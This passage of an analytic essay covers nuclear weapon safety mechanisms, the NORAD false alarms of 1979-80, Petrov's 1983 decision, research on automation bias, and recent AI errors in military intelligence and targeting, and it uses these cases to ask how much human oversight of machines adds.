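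In a severe enough fire, even the barrier and the stronglinks will fail, so the weapon also contains weaklinks, parts that it needs for a detonation but that fail harmlessly before the stronglinks do. This protection depends on melting points rather than on anyone's honesty or attention. A common weaklink is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a relatively low temperature, so burning jet fuel destroys the capacitor while the barrier still holds.

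This approach assumes that the weaklink gets as hot as the stronglink. In the first generation of these weapons, the capacitor that served as the weaklink was not always close enough to the stronglink, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a stronglink before the weaklink failed. A later design avoided this by using a small explosive pellet in both safety roles. The stronglink holds the pellet out of position so that the detonator cannot set off the main charge, and the pellet is also the weaklink that fails in a fire.

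*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the numerical safety limits to a letter of 14 March 1968 from the Pentagon official Carl Walske. The current standards limit the probability of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime and one in a million per accident. They also require that, if the conventional explosive around the nuclear material goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million.

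The conventional explosive must detonate with extremely precise timing to produce the intended nuclear explosion. A bullet or a fire would probably set it off at one point, which should scatter the nuclear material instead of compressing it. Something like this happened when bombers crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium, but there was no nuclear detonation.

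If each of the 32 accidents had involved one weapon that just met the limit for accidents, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 32 in a million. Most of those accidents happened before the limits existed, so the real risk was probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. Donnell explains that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident, so engineers must argue from the design and the physics of the parts.

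### Making sure a proper order gets through

Most of these safeguards make it a little more likely that a proper order will fail, so the United States adds backups to help ensure that such an order gets through. If the president dies, authority passes to the vice-president and then along a legal line of succession. If one command post is lost, others can take over, including some in the air. The Navy's E-6 aircraft is meant to provide a communication link that survives an attack, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). In an April 2017 test, the control system aboard an E-6 launched an unarmed Minuteman missile from California.

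Backup routes follow the "either of two" rule, so a proper order fails only if every route fails. But a false order would also need only one route, so the crew must authenticate the message whichever way it arrives. An airborne launch would work even if every ground crew had been compromised, according to Wiese, and preventing a wrongful launch then depends on the aircraft's crew and the codes.

The military tests many of these links. The Nautilus Institute lists annual launches by the airborne system and twice-yearly simulated launches from the ground. It also finds that Strategic Command does not combine its measure of how reliably crews receive and carry out orders with its estimates of weapon reliability. The overall chance that a proper order would lead to a working weapon is therefore unknown.

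### Did the Air Force set its launch codes to zeros?

Officers have often resisted safeguards because they feared the safeguards would block a proper order. Bellovin writes that the military strongly opposed permissive action links, partly because it resented the suggestion that it could not be trusted and partly because it feared the locks would fail. The generals accepted the locks when they realised that locked weapons could be stationed closer to the front. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

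The fear of failure had some basis. According to Elliott, a wire inside the W47 warhead was supposed to prevent a nuclear reaction until the arming mechanism pulled it out. The wire became brittle with age and could break as it was pulled out, which would have left the warhead useless, so the designers abandoned the idea.

Improvements inside the warhead also came slowly. In 1974, Sandia questioned the safety of some air-delivered weapons on alert, but weapons that fell short of the 1968 limits stayed on alert until 1990. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons still had no stronglinks that required a distinctive signal, because their firing systems had no room for them.

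In the best-known accusation, Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than about an unauthorized one. The Air Force later told Congress that no crew had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The dispute is about a control on the missile's launch system, which Bellovin distinguishes from a permissive action link inside the warhead.

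Blair answered the denial with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual states that the code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual does not prove that the switches stayed there during a launch, but Blair says they did, and that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. The earliest checklist he found with such a step dates from March 1978.

The strongest evidence is the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews only with a launch order. Crews therefore had the code until then, so it could not have stopped them from launching without authority, whether or not it was eight zeros.

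Accounts of why the Air Force made the change differ. Bellovin credits Blair with alerting Congress and the public. Blair himself says Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep. It then needed a technical barrier to make up for relaxing the two-person rule.

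## How does an early-warning system check its own alarms?

Codes, votes and stronglinks can't prevent a launch that the president orders because of a false alarm, so the early-warning system has to catch its own errors before they reach him. It compares readings from different kinds of sensor, and officers at several command posts confer about what their screens show. Declassified American records describe how this worked in 1979 and 1980, when the system falsely reported large Soviet attacks.

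### What a second sensor adds

Under the rule of dual phenomenology, ground radars that track the missile itself should confirm what the infrared satellites report. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms for the Armed Services Committee, describe this cross-check as a fundamental feature of the American system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

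Satellites and radars both make mistakes, but usually different ones. A satellite can mistake some natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground for a rocket motor. Engineers can't simply make the satellite less sensitive, because it might then miss a real launch. In October 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A satellite that detects rocket motors would not have made that mistake.

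A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the second sensor adds. Suppose an attack happens on one day in 100,000, each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the satellite would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,099 alarms would be real, or about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

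P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

The radar would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, it would also confirm one in 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, which is 10. When both give an alarm, the attack would therefore be real in 98 cases out of 108, or about 91 per cent.

If the radar instead repeats half of the satellite's false alarms, it would confirm 5,000 of them. Only 98 of the 5,098 double alarms, or about 2 per cent, would be real. The radar would add almost nothing, even though it was just as accurate by itself.

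The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. The last column below repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone, no radar data yet | 1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, but an independent radar sees nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
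| Both alarms, independent errors | 91% | 99.9% |
| Both alarms, radar repeats half of the satellite's false alarms | 2% | 66% |

The absence of missiles on radar is strong evidence that an alarm is false, provided the radar is working and has had time to detect them. An officer who uses this reasoning still has to guess the most important number, the chance of an attack on a given day, because nobody knows it.

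### From the duty officers to the president

In 1980 four command posts watched for missiles: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and that centre's backup in Maryland. Satellites and Pave Paws, a radar system for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. Officers outside NORAD could therefore see a submarine attack both directly from the sensors and through NORAD's computers.

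Ambiguous data led to up to three levels of conference. Duty officers at the four posts first held a *missile display conference* to compare what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but none had been held when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

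At the lowest level, the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. That is about one possible threat every five days, a much higher rate than the invented false-alarm rate above. There were only four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980.

Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, joined one of the four by telephone at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. A radar on the West Coast had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told his superior in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer in the Pentagon should technically have called in the defence secretary and other top officials.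 The duty officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He added that the staff could have reached the president instantly, but could have given him only uncertain data.

Even a correct detection could start an alarm. In mid-March 1980, the Soviets launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. According to a White House memo, the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Bombers went to a higher state of readiness and the president's emergency command plane began to roll. The conference ended five minutes after it began, once the officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

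In these two cases, sensors had detected something real that had to be identified. The two largest alarms of the period began inside NORAD's computer system. A second kind of sensor could reveal such an error but not prevent it.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

NORAD was then developing a computer system called 427M and tested new software on the machines that handled live warnings. Its staff had seen the danger and asked for an isolated test system, but the request failed for lack of funds. On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack passed from the test software into the live warning displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command posts.

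Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a report to President Carter (forwarded in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also had data straight from the sensors, so within a minute they noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's own staff noticed at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

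Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its formal assessment. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off to intercept an attack, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him. Brown said no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

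According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was already running as part of a test and crossed into the live system for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive calls press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. A review board spent months trying to reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that the board could not reproduce it exactly, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

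Brown had told Carter in November that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". His remedy was to ban connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the first case, the computer of a radar not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position after a mistaken instruction.

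A general supervised both tests. Participants in the second had known about it for three days and were connected by telephone, so they recognised the false data at once. The new precautions made officers ready to disbelieve test data, but did not stop it from getting through.

Brown's account did not satisfy everyone at the White House. The State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of historical documents, reproduces a note in which Carter told Brown that the president should have heard about the mistake immediately. The deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained that it was impossible to tell from the report what had happened.

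### June 1980: a line check that looked like an attack

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. As long as they kept arriving, the command posts knew the lines worked.

A small computer called a multiplexer took the results from NORAD's main computer and arranged them into messages for transmission. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros in these messages with twos. The errors affected different command posts at different times, so one might receive a report of 200 missiles while another received nothing unusual.

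The sensors and the main computer worked correctly throughout. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data bypassed the multiplexer. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, so its officers could not see the alarm.

A first false report on 28 May lasted only seconds, and nobody acted on it. The next began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's report with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter:

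| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screens show two missiles launched from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The number starts to rise and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | Its screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screens show 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
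| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD almost at once and learned that it had no sign of a launch. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the direct lines from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different posts.

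Even so, the response continued for a while. The president's emergency command plane taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet circulated by national security adviser Brzezinski (1980). In the Pentagon, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference also triggered protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

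This may also be the night that Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, described in his memoirs. He wrote that Brzezinski was told by telephone at three in the morning of an attack by 2,200 missiles, and was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but the hour fits June 1980 better. So does the number, because the faulty chip produced figures made up of twos and zeros.

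After the 3 June alarm, NORAD installed a software trap to recognise the error if it recurred. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as on that day to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the trap did not stop the false messages from reaching Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers held only a missile display conference, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

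In both November and June, equipment or software meant for testing the warning system supplied the false attack. Brown told Carter that the June alarms, unlike the one in November, did not come from improper test procedures, and it is true that nobody ran a test wrongly on 3 June. But the chip could cause a false alarm only because the message that tested the lines looked like a warning of attack, and the second June alarm came while engineers were trying to reproduce the first.

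The diagnosis was uncertain. In July, Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause, but the investigators still blamed the chip.

### The repairs

NORAD made several changes that did not depend on knowing exactly why either fault had occurred. For example, it built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs so that staff could test software without using the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, put the facility's cost at $16 million.

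NORAD also changed the line-check messages to an ordinary communications format with no space for a missile count. A real warning message now set off an alarm at NORAD, where a new display showed what NORAD was sending to the other posts. The commander had to release each outgoing warning.

Other changes dealt with errors inside the messages. New software traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender calculates from the contents of a message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the message changed on the way. This works only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part, because a number calculated afterwards would match the corrupted message.

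Strategic Air Command also changed its rules. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the command would now wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence, or until it received a warning directly from the sensors. The always/never tradeoff therefore applied to starting bomber engines as well as to firing missiles, because the new rule made a false alert less likely but left the bombers less ready for a real attack that showed up only on NORAD's line.

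The auditors blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. They found no link to the slow purchasing rules that Hart and Goldwater suspected had left NORAD with outdated computers. They traced the wider troubles of the 427M system to divided management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers, which were not designed for time-critical work. Because these computers lacked capacity, NORAD had to postpone 49 of the warning system's requirements. The system was five years late. The auditors judged that the November and June alarms had been preventable, but that false launch reports could recur because no design covers every exception.

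Four years later Bowsher (1985), the head of the same office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had not stopped. He also reported that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had removed only about half of the differences. In June 1980 officers had recognised the false alarm partly because their screens disagreed. Disagreement is a less useful clue if screens sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, or during a real attack.

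Outsiders still cannot judge all the repairs. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo declassified in January 2025, is redacted where it describes the new warning procedures and the expert task force's first findings.

### Brown's "human safeguards"

Brown did not expect the repairs to end false alarms. On 7 June he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A week later, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) recommended telling the public that the department had made "human safeguards" part of the warning system. Brown was confident that the people in the system would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data.

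In each case officers recognised the error within minutes, and the military took only reversible steps. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But the officers caught the error because they could compare the false warning with the sensors' own data, which reached them by a path the fault had not affected. Without that data, they could have rejected the alarm only because it looked implausible. Modern systems that merge sensor data, such as Pathfinder, need to preserve such a path so that operators can catch errors in the merging.

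The June fault was also easy to recognise because it showed numbers that jumped around and missiles that had supposedly landed without exploding. A fault that showed a steady two missiles on every screen would have been harder to dismiss. Hart and Goldwater asked what would have happened if a real attack had followed the stray data while the officers were still looking for the source of the error. They found no answer, and they doubted that a checklist could cover every such case.

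Timing also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the alarms could have turned out worse during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Tests would have been especially dangerous because the sensors would have detected real launches. As the calculation above shows, two warnings that coincide by chance look just like two sensors confirming an attack.

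People caught all four of the false or mistaken alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, but four cases are too few to prove that they will catch every one. If officers had a one in ten chance of missing each error, they would still catch all four about two times in three. The good record may also have made people complacent. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

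## Does a person in the loop check the machine or repeat it?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false alarms by comparing them with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. An officer who sees only the machine's conclusion can't make that comparison. He can approve or reject the conclusion, but if he has no other grounds for choosing, his approval adds no evidence that it is correct.

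A person in the loop adds safety only if they have information the machine did not supply, enough time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to refuse. A Minuteman crew never sees the warning behind a launch order, so it might catch a forged order but not a genuine one based on a false alarm.

A person can also make the result worse by overruling a machine that is right. Suppose a machine gives a wrong verdict once in 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors. In 100,000 cases the machine would make 100 errors and the supervisor would correct 80 of them. If he also overruled more than 80 of the 99,900 correct verdicts, or about one in 1,250, he would add more errors than he removed. He might still be useful if he could only stop a launch and never start one, because a wrongful launch cannot be undone, while submarines could still retaliate after a mistaken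 refusal to launch.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The satellite system, which had been operating only since the previous year, showed five missiles rising from the American silo fields. Petrov had to decide whether to report an attack to his superiors.

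Petrov judged the alarm to be false because it showed only five missiles, and he had heard repeatedly that the United States would open a war with a massive strike. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

Radar could not immediately show whether the attack was real. A satellite could detect a missile that had climbed five or ten miles, but a ground radar could not detect it until it rose above the curve of the Earth, probably about ten minutes after launch, as with American radars. Petrov would have expected empty radar screens in the first minutes either way. By the time an empty screen was evidence against an attack, about a third of the missiles' flight time would have passed.

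Sunlight reflected off high clouds caused the alarm. Soviet satellites viewed the edge of the Earth from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The designers chose this view partly because it made clouds and snow less likely to cause false alarms. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. The Soviet Union apparently responded by launching satellites into a different orbit to view the same missile fields from a second angle.

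Petrov's reasoning was sound, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the satellite alarm alone meant an even chance of a real attack, and that half of all false alarms would show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would. An alarm showing only a few missiles is then 50 times as likely to be false as real, so the chance of a real attack falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

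His decision is the usual argument for keeping people in the loop. He used knowledge of American strategy that the satellites did not supply, and he was free to act on it. A program could have applied the same rule about small attacks, but only if its designers had thought of it beforehand.

The decision also depended on luck. If the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles, the same reasoning would have put the chance of a real attack at 66 per cent, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched by mistake. Petrov's rule would also have failed if the United States had begun with a small strike on the Soviet leadership. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that he believed they would have reported an attack.

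Even so, a report from Petrov would not have launched anything by itself. Forden suggests that Soviet commanders may have been unwilling to start a war on data from a new system, and Soviet forces at the time planned mainly to absorb a first strike before retaliating. Petrov prevented one step toward a possible war, but nobody knows how many other people would also have had to mistake the false alarm for an attack.

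### How often do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. In a warning centre, an officer who believed a false alarm would make an error of commission, and one who overlooked a real attack because the screen showed no warning would make an error of omission.

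During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures in which the automated systems that tracked aircraft and told friend from foe made errors, and crews followed the established practice of leaving the equipment in its automated settings. This made it easy for a crew to accept the machine's identification without judging whether it was right.

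Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to such advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. After most answers, a supposed team member offered a recommendation, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was right.

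Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn's model gives a rate of 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

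However, these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Respondents got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to follow a tested adviser. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about who defers to an algorithm, but weaker evidence about who defers too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check each aircraft against the guide.

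| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the algorithm was right, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

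Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The figures probably overstate this aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received algorithmic advice in 44 per cent of them, they received it in about 519 rounds, and the analysis covers 516.

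The cadets' advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, but the researchers did not assign people to that training at random, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. It may understate automation bias in a warning centre, because respondents had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer whose screen already shows a missile launch sees the machine's answer before forming their own.

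### Why reliable machines make poor supervisors of people

More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a system gives one wrong verdict in 10,000 and an operator reviews 20 verdicts a day. He would meet an error about once in 500 working days. On almost every other day, a quick glance would lead to the same result as a careful review, with less effort. His supervisor might not notice if he started only glancing. The operator would also get worse at recognising errors, because he would have few chances to practise.

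Similar habits form with chatbots. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that users spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the system's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this reliance "cognitive surrender".

Work in a nuclear warning centre encourages two opposite habits. Officers learn to trust a quiet screen because it has been right every day, and they may learn to dismiss alarms showing a nuclear attack, as Brown feared in 1980, because every one has been false. An officer who rejected every such alarm without looking would have a perfect record so far, so the record alone can't show how carefully anyone checked.

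### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, so the document commanders received looked like any other.

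The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the officials found the error. The analyst may therefore have trusted the machine too much or had no way to check it. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

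By the usual definition, the military had a human in the loop throughout, since the analyst approved the report and commanders approved the preparations. But the commanders' approval added little, because they had only the report to go on, and its familiar format hid where the conclusion had come from. In June 1980, officers had realized something was wrong because the numbers on their screens kept jumping. The report was well written and contained no such sign, and only the people who went back to the evidence caught the error.

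Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

The officials also had time to look again. A president facing a reported missile attack would have only minutes, and might not know that a chatbot had shaped some of the intelligence in front of him. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who led much of the Pentagon's early work on AI, warned of this a year before CNN's report. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he argued that generative AI used outside the nuclear system could still influence assessments that shape nuclear decisions.

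### Why keep a person who makes mistakes?

Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, and he accepts that people will always be "highly fallible". He still wants people to make the launch decision, because he believes machines cannot replicate human common sense, understanding of context and moral judgement. This claim about what machines can do is the weaker part of the case for human control, since it could stop being true as they improve.

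Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military knowledge needed to tell whether it is a real threat. Petrov used such knowledge when he considered how the United States would start a war.

Defenders of human control also value accountability. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". But accountability makes people more careful only if they can affect the outcome, and an analyst who must sign reports he cannot verify is blamed for errors he had no way to prevent.

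Two apparent human weaknesses can also be useful. People take time to decide, and during that time the radars may show that an alarm is false. They are also reluctant to kill. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. This bias would be a flaw in someone who only had to estimate whether an attack was real, but it makes an officer who must decide whether to fire less likely to launch wrongly, though also less likely to carry out a proper order.

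But people under stress do not always hold back. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Machines have also reassured people during false alarms. In January 1995, Russian radar technicians saw a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of an American missile sent to blind Russia's radars. President Boris Yeltsin activated the device for contacting his military advisers in a nuclear emergency. Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields, and Forden is fairly confident that they showed Yeltsin no massive attack was coming. American sensors had reassured officers in a similar way in 1979 and 1980.

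The cases suggest that people and machines should each be able to stop an attack, but neither should be able to start one alone. The Vincennes crew's mistake would have been harmless if the ship had been able to fire only at aircraft that its combat system also classed as hostile. As with the two-person rule, this requirement would make a justified attack more likely to fail.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

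The most effective way to reduce automation bias, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, is to design systems that encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Machine-generated explanations are less reliable because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They also come from the system under review, so they are not independent evidence. To check the output, a warning officer needs the original sensor data, and an intelligence analyst needs documents such as the ship's manifest.

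The order of the steps may also matter. A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, as respondents did in the aircraft experiments, can compare the two. This takes longer and works only where a person can do the task without the machine.

Shanahan proposes requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such a disclosure might have led commanders to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner. Disclosures would become less useful if almost every report included one, because readers would no longer know which reports needed a closer look.

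The cadets' results give some reason to think that training could also help. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. But training individuals can't correct a policy that requires them to accept too many errors. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in the Gaza war had acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably mistaken, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, more careful operators would have needed permission to apply a stricter standard.

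Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, described the human role in more general terms a few months before CNN's report. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reports his view that AI could determine what to hit, provided people were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended. Testing can justify that confidence in a system as a whole, but a commander cannot learn from it whether a particular target is one of the system's rare mistakes.

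Another approach is to have the machine recheck its own data. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the military's AI targeting system. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could catch old data, but a person still needs a separate source to catch an error that the system repeats.

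All these measures take time, and militaries often adopt AI to save time. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the day of the Minab strike. Using Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier matched the targeting performance of a group of more than 2,000. If 20 people split 1,000 targets over a twelve-hour shift, each target would get about fourteen minutes of one person's time, including review. The staffing of the Iran operation is not public, so this calculation only illustrates the time pressure.

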